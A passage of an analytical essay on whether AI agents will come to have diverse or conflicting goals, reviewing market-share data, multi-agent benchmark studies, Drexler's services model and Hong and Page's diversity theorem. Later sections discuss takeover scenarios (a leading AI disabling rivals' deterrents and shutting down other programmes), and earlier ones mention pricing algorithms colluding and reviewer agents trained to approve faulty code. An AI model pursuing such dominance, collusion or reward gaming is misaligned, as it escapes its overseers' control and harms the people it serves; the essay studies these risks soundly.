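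The savings from a specialised model also have to cover the cost of preparing it. If preparation costs $40,000 and the model saves $8 a task, it breaks even after 5,000 tasks. A specialised model can therefore pay for itself on common jobs, but rare jobs will probably still be done by a general model.

Researchers have built systems of this kind, which they call cascades. According to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), a paper on how companies manage models from several suppliers, one cascade, FrugalGPT, cut costs by up to 98 per cent while matching the quality of the best model. That figure is the best case, but the arithmetic makes large savings plausible.

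Nothing in the example gives the two models different goals. If the company is an insurer, both the small model and the frontier model process its claims, and when one fails at a claim, the other takes over the same task. Adding fifty more models would reduce costs further, but there would still be only one goal. *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (Mills, Axios, 2026) describes routing as turning models into interchangeable commodities. If a company can swap one model for another in the middle of a job, it is using both to pursue its own goal.

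The economic argument for diverse goals depends on the premise about owners, because the same small model is given an opposing goal when a policyholder uses it to argue for a larger payout.

### What owners want from their agents

People and firms already have conflicting interests, and agents that do what their separate owners want will inherit those conflicts. This would be true even if computing power were free and one model did every job. The premise about owners is therefore enough to support the conclusion, and the other four premises mainly explain why there would be so many kinds of agent.

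Agents' goals may conflict even more sharply than their owners' interests. Hadfield and Koh build on the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that a negotiator can gain by sending a representative who is less eager to make a deal. A human representative with exactly the right preferences is hard to find, but an owner could in principle choose an AI agent's preferences quite freely. Suppose a sale would create a gain of $100 for two owners to divide, and each would privately settle for $40. If one owner sends an agent that rejects anything under $60, the other does better to accept $40 than to lose the sale, so the first owner gets $60. But if both owners send such agents, the agents demand $120 between them and the sale falls through, although the owners themselves would gladly have agreed. Hadfield and Koh warn of a race to the bottom in which this competition destroys the gains from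 trade.

Other pressures might make owners choose similar agents. The value of an agent can depend on which agents others have bought. If one type cooperates best with copies of itself, each purchase makes that type more attractive to the next buyer, as with telephones. But if another type is good at exploiting the popular one, buyers have a reason to choose it instead. Hadfield and Koh regard the outcome as an open question, and economic theory does not settle it.

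The premise also assumes that owners get the agents they asked for. Hadfield and Koh describe a theoretical model by the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than they should, and buyers cannot reliably tell them apart from sound ones. In every stable outcome, the mutants spread until machines produce only machines and human consumption falls to zero. The result depends heavily on buyers being unable to detect the fault, but it shows how competition could favour whatever spreads fastest, however varied the owners' wishes were at the start.

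Agents with opposed goals don't necessarily act against each other. Hadfield and Koh review experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and they cite evidence of similar behaviour among German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. Each algorithm was still working for its own seller, but customers faced something closer to a single seller.

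### Scale, direction and the number of owners

The premise about owners is true today, but it could become less true if a few firms took over most economic activity. Training a model has economies of scale because the developer pays for it once and can then serve any number of customers. If a model costs $1 billion to train, training adds $10 to the cost of each task if the model performs 100 million tasks, and $0.10 if it performs 10 billion. A large supplier can therefore charge less than a small one with an equally good model.

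Using agents may give large firms a further advantage. A firm can use the data its agents generate to improve them, then copy the improvement to every agent it runs. Hadfield and Koh think this feedback could be stronger than in human firms, since people eventually stop benefiting from more data and cannot copy what they have learned into a colleague. If a firm's unit costs keep falling as it produces more, its industry tends to become concentrated in a few large firms.

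Economists have long asked whether one firm could then absorb everything. In 1937, Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets allocate resources so well. He answered that using a market has costs, because people have to find out prices, negotiate and draw up contracts. Inside a firm, a manager simply directs someone to do the work. Direction has costs too, and these grow as the firm does, so Coase argued that a firm expands until arranging one more transaction internally costs as much as buying from outside.

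AI agents could reduce both the cost of dealing with outsiders and the cost of running a large firm. Shared protocols and automated shoppers reduce the first, which favours many small firms. But Hadfield and Koh argue that most obstacles to running a very large firm are human. Information moves slowly between people, and employees who dislike their work need supervision, whereas a developer can in principle design agents that don't shirk. Tomašev and colleagues likewise note that one coordinating agent could deal directly with every member of a group, without layers of management. Whether firms become smaller or larger depends on which cost falls further, and nobody yet has good evidence about that.

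In a theoretical model by Chen, Elliott and Koh, which Hadfield and Koh summarise, firms can merge to combine their capabilities or split to divide them. As AI reduces the cost of keeping different capabilities in one firm, and as different markets come to need similar capabilities, the economy changes abruptly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries. The model does not predict when, or whether, actual economies will reach that point.

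Companies could reduce goal diversity without merging, by replacing employees with agents that pursue only the company's objective. Employees also want promotion, free time or a different boss, so replacing them could leave fewer goals even if there are more agents than there were employees. The economist's view that automation creates variety leaves out this loss. However, Hadfield and Koh stress that developers cannot be sure what their agents are optimising, so some of the agents may have unintended goals.

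Even extreme concentration would leave some diversity. If ten companies divided the world's business between them, they would still have ten conflicting interests, and their customers would have many more. Only a single owner, or owners who agreed on everything, would make the premise false. The economic argument therefore supports the default reading of "inevitable", on which agents' goals will differ unless someone gains enough control to prevent it, but it does not rule out someone gaining that control.

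### How many models businesses use

Usage records give some idea of how far the market has moved in the direction the argument predicts. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied records from Microsoft's cloud service Azure, where they could follow individual firms, and from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which programmers can reach hundreds of models. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft or Amazon, but their study uses recorded usage, which makes it better evidence than most industry surveys.

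On Azure, the share of firms that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25 per cent in mid-2023 to about 50 per cent in mid-2025. Most of these firms still gave over 90 per cent of their usage to a single model. Demirer and colleagues conclude that most firms are experimenting with other models rather than dividing their work among specialist models. In *Demand for LLMs*, an earlier analysis of OpenRouter, Fradkin (2025) found that apps commonly used several models at once. The Azure data suggest that a count of models overstates how evenly firms use them. It also overstates how many suppliers firms have, since OpenAI made nearly all the widely used models on Azure at the time.

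Accounts on OpenRouter, a marketplace designed for switching between models, show a milder version of the same pattern. According to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), an account's favourite model processes on average 79.4 per cent of its tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words). Most accounts therefore seem to rely heavily on one model.

### How suppliers share the market

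No supplier dominated OpenRouter in 2025. The largest developer usually had between 25 and 50 per cent of usage and the next largest between 15 and 30 per cent, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each led at some point in the year. Individual models were replaced even faster. None of the ten most popular models in December, which together accounted for about 60 per cent of usage, had existed in February.

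Use was more concentrated within particular kinds of work. Demirer and colleagues measured this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and four equal suppliers score 4 × 25² = 2,500. Translation scored nearly 8,000, about the same as a market split between two suppliers with 89 and 11 per cent. Programming, health and marketing scored between 3,000 and 5,000. The variety in the overall market therefore came partly from different suppliers leading in different fields, as the economic argument predicts.

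OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately young technology companies, so these shares don't describe the whole market. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* repeats estimates of larger companies' spending on language models. Between 2023 and 2025, Anthropic's share rose from 12 to 40 per cent and Google's from 7 to 21 per cent, while OpenAI's fell from 50 to 27 per cent. If the estimates are right, Anthropic overtook OpenAI, but three suppliers still received 88 per cent of spending in 2025. The paper also reports that only 11 per cent of teams changed supplier in a year, while 66 per cent upgraded to a newer model from an existing supplier. It concludes that companies rarely replace one developer with another and instead add new ones. Low switching alone doesn't establish this, because teams that upgrade to an existing supplier's newer model haven't added a developer.

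The number of developers matters because they decide most of what a model has learned to value before any customer gives it instructions. Demirer and colleagues counted 85 developers on OpenRouter in December 2025, up from 43 in January. Nearly all the growth came from developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. The number of developers that keep their models closed had stayed at ten since April, and entry is difficult because training a frontier model requires so much data, computing power and expertise.

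Different suppliers don't necessarily provide different behaviour, either. *The One-Word Census* (2026) put questions in 96 categories to 105 models from American, Chinese and other developers. In 28 of the categories, a single answer made up at least 80 per cent of all replies. One-word answers are very different from business decisions, but the result suggests that agents from different suppliers can share a bias. This is relevant to a problem that Hadfield and Koh raise about agents that shop for people. The agents' mistakes will cancel out in a large market if the mistakes are independent and lean in no particular direction. If many agents share a bias towards certain marketplaces, prices will stop reflecting what people want, and Hayek's mechanism will work less well.

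### Whether small and specialised models are gaining

Demand on OpenRouter varies with the task. Demirer and colleagues compared models on an index that combines eight tests of ability. Over a month in late 2025, the models people used for programming averaged 0.51, and those for translation averaged 0.32. The best available model scored above 0.7, but 90 per cent of all tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or less. Open-weight models cost roughly 90 per cent less than closed ones of similar measured ability. These findings fit the claim that the best model is often not worth its price.

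Cheap models took a much larger share of use in 2026. Open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens had reached 45 per cent in August 2025, then fallen to about a quarter by the end of that year. By late September 2026 they had about 60 per cent of tokens but only 26 per cent of spending, according to OnlyCFO's *The Current State of AI Tokenomics*, which presents figures from OpenRouter's head of insights. A token from a closed model therefore cost more than four times as much on average. Customers seem to be giving routine work to cheap models and still paying heavily for the most capable ones, as one would expect from the worked example.

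In the same figures, the number of models that process over a trillion tokens a week rises from 3 to 27 in six months. This is weaker evidence of variety than it looks, because total traffic was also growing, from half a trillion tokens a week in January 2025 to 164 trillion by late September 2026, and a model can pass a fixed threshold that way without gaining any share. OpenRouter also makes money by selling access to many models, so it has an interest in showing that customers need them.

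Some of the growth in cheap models comes from firms replacing one model with another. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* reports that Chinese models have had over 30 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic in every week since 8 February 2026, compared with an average of 11 per cent the year before. It gives the example of Lindy, a start-up that moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek to save millions of dollars. The switch did not make the models Lindy used any more diverse.

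Low price and small size are also different things. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, sorts open-weight models by their number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. Models with fewer than 15 billion parameters lost share on OpenRouter up to November 2025, while medium and large ones gained. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, questions whether this amounts to a decline. Aubakirova and colleagues point out that companies often run small models on their own machines, where OpenRouter cannot count them, so total use may have grown.

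The evidence for specialised models is mixed. Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap model that xAI designed for programming, overtook Anthropic's general-purpose models in that field soon after its release in August 2025, although xAI offered it free for a time. But Google's general-purpose models led in just over half of the twelve fields that Demirer and colleagues tracked, so a model can win work in a field without being built for it.

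Open-weight models could matter more for goals than their size or price suggests, because their users can retrain them. Hadfield and Koh note that a firm can alter how such a model behaves by adding its own data. The move towards open weights therefore lets owners change a model's trained values as well as its instructions. It is unclear how many do so, and those who use an unmodified model through a hosting company share it with many others. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) presents data on hosted open-weight models in which five of sixteen model families received 87.4 per cent of the requests.

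## The engineering argument for many specialised agents

Even if one company owned every AI agent in the world, its engineers might prefer to build many specialised agents. These are easier to test and replace than one system that does everything, and agents that work in different ways may together solve a problem that none of them could solve alone. It is less clear that these advantages would lead to agents with different goals, because an engineer who divides a job among ten agents normally wants all ten to serve the same end.

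### Services in place of a single agent

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) contains the fullest version of the engineering argument. Drexler starts from the way people develop AI, as a series of separate tasks such as designing a network, training it and testing the result. Earlier writers had often pictured advanced AI as a single mind that rewrites its own code to become more intelligent. He reasons that advances in AI will let people gradually automate all human tasks, including those that remain in AI research, so each advance will speed up the next. When he wrote, programs could already search for better network designs within limits that people had set.

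In this account, better AI helps to produce better AI, but no system has to improve itself. The tools that develop a product remain separate from the product. A translation program, for example, doesn't need to be able to design new AI systems. It takes in a text, produces a translation and stops. Even if it drew on superhuman knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry to translate well, it would have no reason to plan for anything after the translation is finished.

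Drexler calls the whole collection comprehensive AI services. It would eventually cover every task that people want done, including developing new services. Customers could get whatever a general agent might offer, and some of the services would themselves be agents built for particular tasks. He concludes that a general agent that transforms itself would be harder to build and would add little of value. His argument resembles the patchwork AGI hypothesis but relies more on good engineering practice than on price. Developers can test a stable product extensively before releasing it, and they can pool experience from many copies, as when one development system learns from millions of miles of driving a day.

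Drexler also expects instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources or resisting shutdown, to arise mainly from open-ended goals. He uses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to argue that even a very intelligent system can have a small, short-term task. He presents the services model partly as a description of where AI is heading and partly as a recommendation, so he does not claim that AI will take the form of many bounded services whatever people choose.

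### Whether tools would stay tools

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes the best-known case against relying on systems of limited autonomy. It argues against "tool AI", an idea older than Drexler's, which Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described in the early 2010s. A tool AI works out the best action and shows it to a person, as a map app suggests a route, but leaves the person to carry it out.

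Gwern objects on economic grounds that people want results more than advice, and that a person who has to approve each step slows everything down. Suppose a person accounts for half the time a trading system takes to reach a decision. Even if the software became infinitely fast, the system could only double its speed, because the person's half would remain. A rival that removed the person would not have this limit. The gain from removing people also grows as the software improves. In chess played by teams of people and computers, the human partners chose most of the moves at first, but from about 2007 their mistakes increasingly decided who lost.

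Gwern also argues that agents learn better than tools. A system that can choose which examples to study, which experiments to run and how long to think gets more from the same data and computing power. In principle, the best agent can't do worse than the best tool, because an agent can always give advice instead of acting. Gwern notes that this proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

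The economic objection is strong against systems that only give advice. Developers seem to be responding to the demand it describes. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that campaigns on the dangers of AI, reports that companies are trying to build agents because their users want them. The objection is weaker against Drexler's services, which can act without asking permission as long as their tasks are bounded. For example, an agent that books a flight without consulting its owner is finished once it has the ticket. Many of Gwern's examples of useful agency, such as choosing which part of an image to examine, are also small actions that a bounded service could take. Competition could therefore reward autonomy without rewarding open-ended goals.

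The human role of connecting the services is harder to defend against Gwern's argument. In Drexler's model, people say what they want, commission the services and judge the results. In an otherwise automated process they would be the slow step, and a company could gain speed by having an AI system decide what to do next. *Tools want to become agents* adds a reason why the AI might suggest this itself. If someone asks an AI for the best plan their resources allow, and the AI is their most effective resource, the best plan may be one that the AI carries out itself.

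### An agent made of services

Suppose a company links four services. One studies the market, another proposes products, another buys materials, and the last measures sales and sends the figures to the first. Each finishes its work in an hour and keeps no plans for the next day. But if the loop runs for years and its next actions depend on the sales figures, it tends to increase sales. Under the definition used here, the loop is an agent with an open-ended goal, although none of the services has that goal. More money and computing power would help it, as they would help a single agent with the same goal.

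Drexler denies that a collection of services is equivalent to an agent that maximises a utility function, and it need not be. Translation, weather forecasting and medical imaging could serve separate customers without a common measure of success. But he accepts that societies and organisations can be drawn towards instrumental goals, and says that the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour need further study. The four services become an agent because something measures their joint result and has the authority to act on that measurement, so we can learn little about the diversity of goals by counting services.

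### How a weak problem-solver can improve a team

A different engineering argument is that variety produces better answers. It is based on a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004, often summarised as "diversity trumps ability".

In their model, a problem is a finite set of possible solutions, and each solution *x* has a value *V*(*x*). A problem-solver starts from some solution *x* and searches until it reaches a solution φ(*x*) that it can't improve. Its ability is the average value it reaches across all starting points. Members of a team take turns, each starting where the previous one stopped, until none of them can improve the result.

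In this invented example, five bridge designs have scores from 20 to 100. Three programs try to improve whichever design they receive, and each design is equally likely to be the starting point.

| Score of the starting design | Program A reaches | Program B reaches | Program C reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| 40 | 100 | 80 | 40 |
| 60 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| 80 | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
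| **Average** | **92** | **88** | **64** |

A and B are the best programs, but B can't improve any design at which A stops. Running A and then B therefore averages 92, the same as A alone. C is by far the worst of the three, but it can improve the one design where A gets stuck, so A and C together always reach 100.

Hong and Page compared two ways of choosing a team from a large pool that contains many copies of each program. If an engineer picks the ten ablest members of the pool, all ten will be copies of A, and they will average 92 however long they work. If the engineer picks ten at random and the three programs are equally common, the team will include C and at least one of the others with probability

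1 − (2/3)¹⁰ − (1/3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.98.

Any such team always reaches 100.

The theorem depends on several conditions. No problem-solver may make a solution worse, so *V*(φ(*x*)) is at least *V*(*x*), and none may find the best solution from every starting point. One problem-solver must have the highest average ability. The pool and the team must be large enough. Finally, for every solution short of the best, someone in the pool must be able to improve it. The result depends most on this last condition, because a large random team will contain every available method and so can never get stuck. Without C, everyone would get stuck at the design that scores 80.

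In 2014, the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticised both the theorem and how people used it. She considered the mathematics trivial, since it compares copies of one problem-solver with a team that contains every method. She also argued that the diverse teams in Hong and Page's computer simulations succeeded because their members were chosen at random, rather than because they were diverse. The philosopher Daniel Singer defended diversity as the explanation in 2019. The bridge example supports him, because an engineer who deliberately paired A with C would get the full benefit without choosing anything at random. Thompson's complaint about the theorem is harder to answer. The theorem proves that a less able member can help by filling a gap, but it assumes that someone available can fill every gap, and it leaves out the overhead of passing work around.

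All the problem-solvers in the model also rank solutions by the same function *V*, so they differ in method but share one goal. Suppose instead that C prefers cheap bridges, and the design that scores 80 is the cheapest. C would then replace the best design with that one whenever it could, and A could not improve on it, so the pair would always finish at 80. In this example, a difference in method raises the average from 92 to 100, but a difference in goals lowers it to 80.

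### From problem-solvers to AI models

Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) apply this line of thought to AI in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*. They expect major scientific discoveries to come from teams of AI agents that think differently from one another, and they criticise the industry for concentrating on ever more capable individual models. They argue that a diverse team explores more possible solutions and is less likely to settle on an answer too soon. Researchers nearly abandoned the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers after an influential mid-twentieth-century study seemed to rule it out, but a few dissenters kept working on it and were proved right. A team can also include both cautious and bold members, whereas a single investigator finds it hard to be both.

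These historical cases show that dissent can be useful, but not how often it is, because communities that kept pursuing many theories and gained nothing from it are less prominent in the history of science.

Singer and Garzino Demo argue that agents must differ deeply enough to make different errors. Asking a model to criticise its own answer is useful but limited, because the model usually still has the gaps in knowledge that caused the mistake. They make a similar objection to "mixture of experts" models, which send each piece of text to a few specialised parts of one network, because developers train all the parts together on a single measure of error. Engineers can get some variety by adding randomness to a model's answers, or by telling one copy to reason as an economist and another as a political theorist. The deepest variety comes from different training data or different kinds of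 network.

Singer and Garzino Demo also claim that AI teams avoid most of the problems that disagreement causes among people. Models with different designs don't resent one another, and many can work in parallel, so the remaining problems should be manageable and often negligible. Experiments with AI teams can test this claim.

### Why computing budgets have to match

A team of five agents makes at least five times as many calls to a model as one agent that answers once. If the team does better, the cause could be the teamwork or the extra computation, which often helps on its own. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70 per cent of the time and its errors are independent. The majority of five separate answers will be right 84 per cent of the time. If five agents debated and got 80 per cent right, they would score ten points higher than a single agent but four points lower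 than a simple vote.

Choi and colleagues found this pattern in experiments on debate in 2025. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, averages their results over 14 combinations of model and test. A single answer was right 67.0 per cent of the time, and a debate among five agents raised this to 71.5 per cent. But a majority vote on the five agents' answers before the debate was right 74.7 per cent of the time.

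Comparing a team of agents with a single agent can be informative even if their computing budgets don't match exactly. If the team uses more computation and still loses, its arrangement did not help on that test, but if it wins, the extra computation may be the reason.

### Teams on questions that need several facts

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled the token budget more strictly than most researchers do. They gave four models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Google multi-hop questions from two collections. Answering such questions, for example where the director of a particular film went to school, requires a chain of facts. They set limits of between 100 and 10,000 thinking tokens, the text a model produces while it reasons towards an answer, and each team shared the same total limit as a single agent. They tried five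 kinds of team, including pairs that debated, workers that each handled one part of the question, and groups with a designated sceptic.

The single agent came first or was statistically tied for first at every token limit except the lowest. With 1,000 tokens, it answered 41.8 per cent of questions correctly on average, while debate, the best kind of team, answered 38.8 per cent. With 10,000 tokens, the single agent led a team with different roles by only 0.3 percentage points, but it generally used fewer tokens. Teams did better with 100 tokens, which is too few for any useful reasoning.

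Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single agent can read, and *M* the messages that members of a team write on the basis of *C*. The mutual information *I*(*Y*; *C*) measures how much *C* reduces uncertainty about *Y*, and the theorem states that

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*).

A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises. An ideal single agent could write the same messages to itself and reach any conclusion a colleague could reach from them.

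The argument assumes that the single agent makes full use of what it reads. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70 per cent of the text with random words, a team that worked step by step overtook the single agent. The argument also assumes that the messages depend only on *C*. An agent trained on different data may add information that isn't in *C*, which is the kind of contribution Singer and Garzino Demo have in mind. These experiments don't test that possibility, because each team used a single underlying model.

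The results suggest that different methods could still be valuable. On 1,175 questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 389 times as a single agent and 337 times as a step-by-step team, but the team was right on 72 questions that the single agent got wrong. A system that always picked the correct answer when either had found it would score 461. Not all of that gain would be due to the team's arrangement, because two attempts by one agent would also differ on some questions. The gain also depends on being able to recognise a correct answer, an ability that Hong and Page's model assumes every problem-solver has.

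### Parallel and sequential work

Question-answering is a narrow test for agents meant to act over many steps. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams on six kinds of longer task. The current version covers 260 configurations, each combining a task, one of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and one of five arrangements. The arrangements were a single agent, independent agents whose answers a program simply joined together, agents under a coordinator, agents that discussed the work as equals, and a hybrid with a coordinator and some direct discussion between agents.

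| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (coordinator) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (discussion) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (discussion) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (coordinator) |
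| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

The average change across all the tasks and teams was −0.3 per cent, but individual results varied enormously. Financial analysis divides naturally into parts. One agent can read the news while another reads company filings and a third studies operations, and a coordinator can combine what they find. The steps of a plan in the computer game Minecraft, however, depend on one another. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the object. A team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to checking an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to the crafting, which was the only necessary job of the three.

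Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same maximum number of reasoning steps, but the teams used 58 to 515 per cent more tokens. This makes the planning results more convincing than the financial ones. Teams did much worse at planning despite using more computation, but that extra computation may explain part of their gain in financial analysis. The small differences on command-line work and software repair may be noise, because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks.

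The researchers also found that adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could complete more than about 45 per cent of a task's cases. Office work was a partial exception, since a single agent already scored well above that level and agents that discussed the work still did slightly better. If the tendency holds, teams will become less useful on any given set of tasks as individual models improve, though engineers may then give teams harder work. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

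This coordination overhead is larger than Singer and Garzino Demo's "often negligible" suggests. Agents have to compress information into messages, and they repeat one another's work. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) varied the size of agent teams that built web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest in teams of around eight and rose in larger teams, while total tokens rose throughout. These figures measure token use, so they don't show which team size produces the best software.

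### What pooled comparisons add

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi collected 516 configurations of agent teams from nine studies and sorted them by the type of baseline used for comparison. Against baselines that sampled several answers from one model or limited both sides' resources, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average and did no better in 74 per cent of comparisons. Some comparisons included both a single answer and a set of sampled answers. The team beat the single answer in 123 of these, but in 53 of the 123 it did not beat the sampled answers.

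These figures don't independently confirm the other two studies, because the collection includes results from Tran and Kiela and from Kim's team. It also isn't a random sample of research, since six of the nine studies were sceptical audits of earlier claims. When researchers enforced a common limit on some resource, the average deficit was only 1.2 points. The pooled results are good evidence that careless comparisons make teams look better than they are, but much weaker evidence that teams are worse in general.

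Sajjadi Mohammadabadi names three circumstances in which communication could help: the agents hold different evidence, an outside check can recognise correct work, or the agents make different mistakes. A further experiment tested the case of different evidence by having five copies of a small version of Llama choose among four candidates. Every copy saw four facts that favoured the wrong candidate and two of the six facts that favoured the right one. A single agent that saw everything chose correctly 92.5 per cent of the time. The debating copies chose correctly 18.2 per cent of the time, less than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. All five copies mentioned all their private facts in only 6 per cent of cases, and an agent rarely abandoned the wrong candidate once the others had named it too.

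The debate did much better than 30 separate votes by agents with the same partial evidence, which were right only 1 per cent of the time. But this doesn't show that the copies learned anything from one another, because when Sajjadi Mohammadabadi replaced their messages with ones taken from other questions, they chose correctly 24.8 per cent of the time, more often than in the real debate. Those runs also used about 50 per cent more tokens, however. An exploratory test combined Llama with a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The two models' mistakes overlapped less, as Singer and Garzino Demo would predict, but voting became only 0.3 points more accurate. Both models were small, and a larger experiment with stronger and more varied models could give a different result.

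### When engineers need goals to conflict

The agents in Tran and Kiela's teams, including the sceptic, all worked towards the right answer. An agent that shares its team's goal can criticise a colleague whenever criticism is useful, just as Gwern's agent can give advice whenever acting would not help. In principle, a friendly reviewer could do anything a hostile one would, if it knew that this served the team. If agents reliably pursued the goal their employer intended, engineers would never need to give them different goals.

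Engineers can't always produce such agents, and when they can't, conflict between agents' goals becomes useful. Suppose an employer wants software that works but can only reward a coding agent when a reviewer accepts a feature. If training also rewards the reviewer for accepted features, it will learn to approve faulty ones. The employer could instead reward the reviewer for each fault that a test can reproduce and penalise it for each false alarm. The coding agent would then tend to seek acceptance and the reviewer to expose faults, so they would have different goals in the sense used here. The test is essential because the reviewer could otherwise earn rewards by inventing faults.

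Opposed rewards can also spread agents across different methods. Suppose two agents are looking for a cure, one method has a 60 per cent chance of working, and another has an independent 40 per cent chance. The chance of finding a cure is 60 per cent if both agents use the better method, but 1 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 76 per cent if they use different ones. If each agent chooses the more promising method, both will choose the same one. But if agents using the same method have to share the credit for its success, each earns an expected 0.3 of the credit when both use the better method, while an agent working alone on the other earns 0.4, so rivalry leads them to use different methods. A coordinator that knew the odds could get the same result without rivalry by assigning the methods.

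Singer and Garzino Demo recommend rewards of this kind. They want teams of models to have "varied and partly conflicting objectives whose interaction produces discovery". The agents' goals would really differ, but they would all serve the discovery that the designers want. An employer who sets two agents against each other can also change their rewards or dissolve the team. The engineering argument therefore partly supports the claim that agents' goals will differ, but only where conflict serves a common purpose more efficiently or reliably than cooperation. This falls well short of showing that diverse goals are unavoidable.

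Different goals also can't replace different methods. A reviewer that is a copy of the coding agent may be rewarded for every fault it finds and still miss the ones the coding agent missed, because it has the same gaps in its knowledge. A reviewer with different training may notice a fault but let it pass if it shares the coding agent's reward. A software buyer therefore has reason to want a reviewer that has different training and a different reward, and that answers to someone other than the supplier. The agents would then conflict because their owners' interests conflict, and the supplier's engineers would have had no reason to create that conflict.

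## Whether one goal could still come to dominate

AIs may start with many different goals, some of which later become dominant. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, an email interview, Schmidhuber predicts that once somebody publishes working code for a self-improving AI, many users will run it with many different goals, which will often conflict with human ones. He expects physics and the supply of resources to then determine which goals help their AIs to multiply and "become dominant in competition with AIs driven by different utility functions". The survivors, in his view, will define in hindsight which values were good. He does not say how long the diversity of goals would last.

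The self-improving AI he had in mind is the Gödel machine, a design he dates to 2003. This program can rewrite any part of itself, but only if it first proves that the rewrite is useful according to its utility function. The user can supply any utility function, which is why he expects that publishing the design will lead to AIs with many different goals. The prediction doesn't depend on this design, because anyone with enough computing power can already download an open-weight model and give it a goal.

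But the timing of publication matters. In the same interview, Schmidhuber says it is highly probable that, within the next few decades, an AI will improve itself from human level to far beyond it in hours or days. One reader commented that this is hard to reconcile with a crowd of competing AIs. If the improvement takes three days and the developer publishes the code after a week, the developer's own AI will already have been superhuman for four days and may be able to stop anyone else from using the code. The variety Schmidhuber predicts would appear only if the code spread before any AI had finished improving itself, or if the improvement were slower than he expects.

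A single goal could also prevail without a rapid climb. AIs with different goals might agree to merge them, one company's model might run almost everywhere, or competition might eliminate every goal except those that spread best.

### A lead that nobody can close

According to the dominance doctrine, AI will take over AI research and turn a small lead into a decisive strategic advantage. In the scenario Amadori and colleagues describe, the leader's AI could ease shortages of computing power by designing better chips, then develop cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate or a missile shield that makes nuclear deterrence useless. The leader could use these capabilities, or threaten to use them, to shut down every other AI programme, which would make its lead permanent.

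This reasoning includes the claim that once AI does the research, any gap between the leader and its rivals can only grow. Whether that is true depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Suppose a developer's capability *A* improves at the rate

*rA*ᵏ,

where *r* is a constant and *k* measures how strongly better AI speeds up research. A rival that uses the same methods follows the same path some months later. If *k* = 1, both grow exponentially and the leader stays ahead by the same percentage for ever. If *k* is less than 1, the percentage lead shrinks. It grows only if *k* is greater than 1, which means that a 1 per cent gain in capability speeds up research by more than 1 per cent. AI that improves AI is therefore not enough to produce a runaway lead, and nobody knows what the value of *k* will be.

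Even a growing lead might not be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, imagine AI passing through a series of capability levels, where AI at level 30 might overwhelm a rival at level 15 but not one only slightly behind. They also cite a 2023 study by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who concluded from the history of earlier general-purpose technologies that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. On this view, military strength depends mainly on large numbers of important weapons such as drones, and robotics is advancing too slowly for their production to leap suddenly. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add the political scientist James Fearon's argument that a state could protect its nuclear deterrent with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

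The leader must also keep its lead against rivals. If extra data and computing power bring diminishing returns, catching up with the frontier is easier than pushing it forward. A rival can distil a leading model, by training its own model on the leader's answers, or steal the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of security, where level 5 would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. A stolen model is useful only to a thief with the chips and skill to run and improve it, but a rival superpower would probably have both. If theft failed, a state that expected to lose could sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres, and its reason to do so would be strongest just before the lead became decisive.

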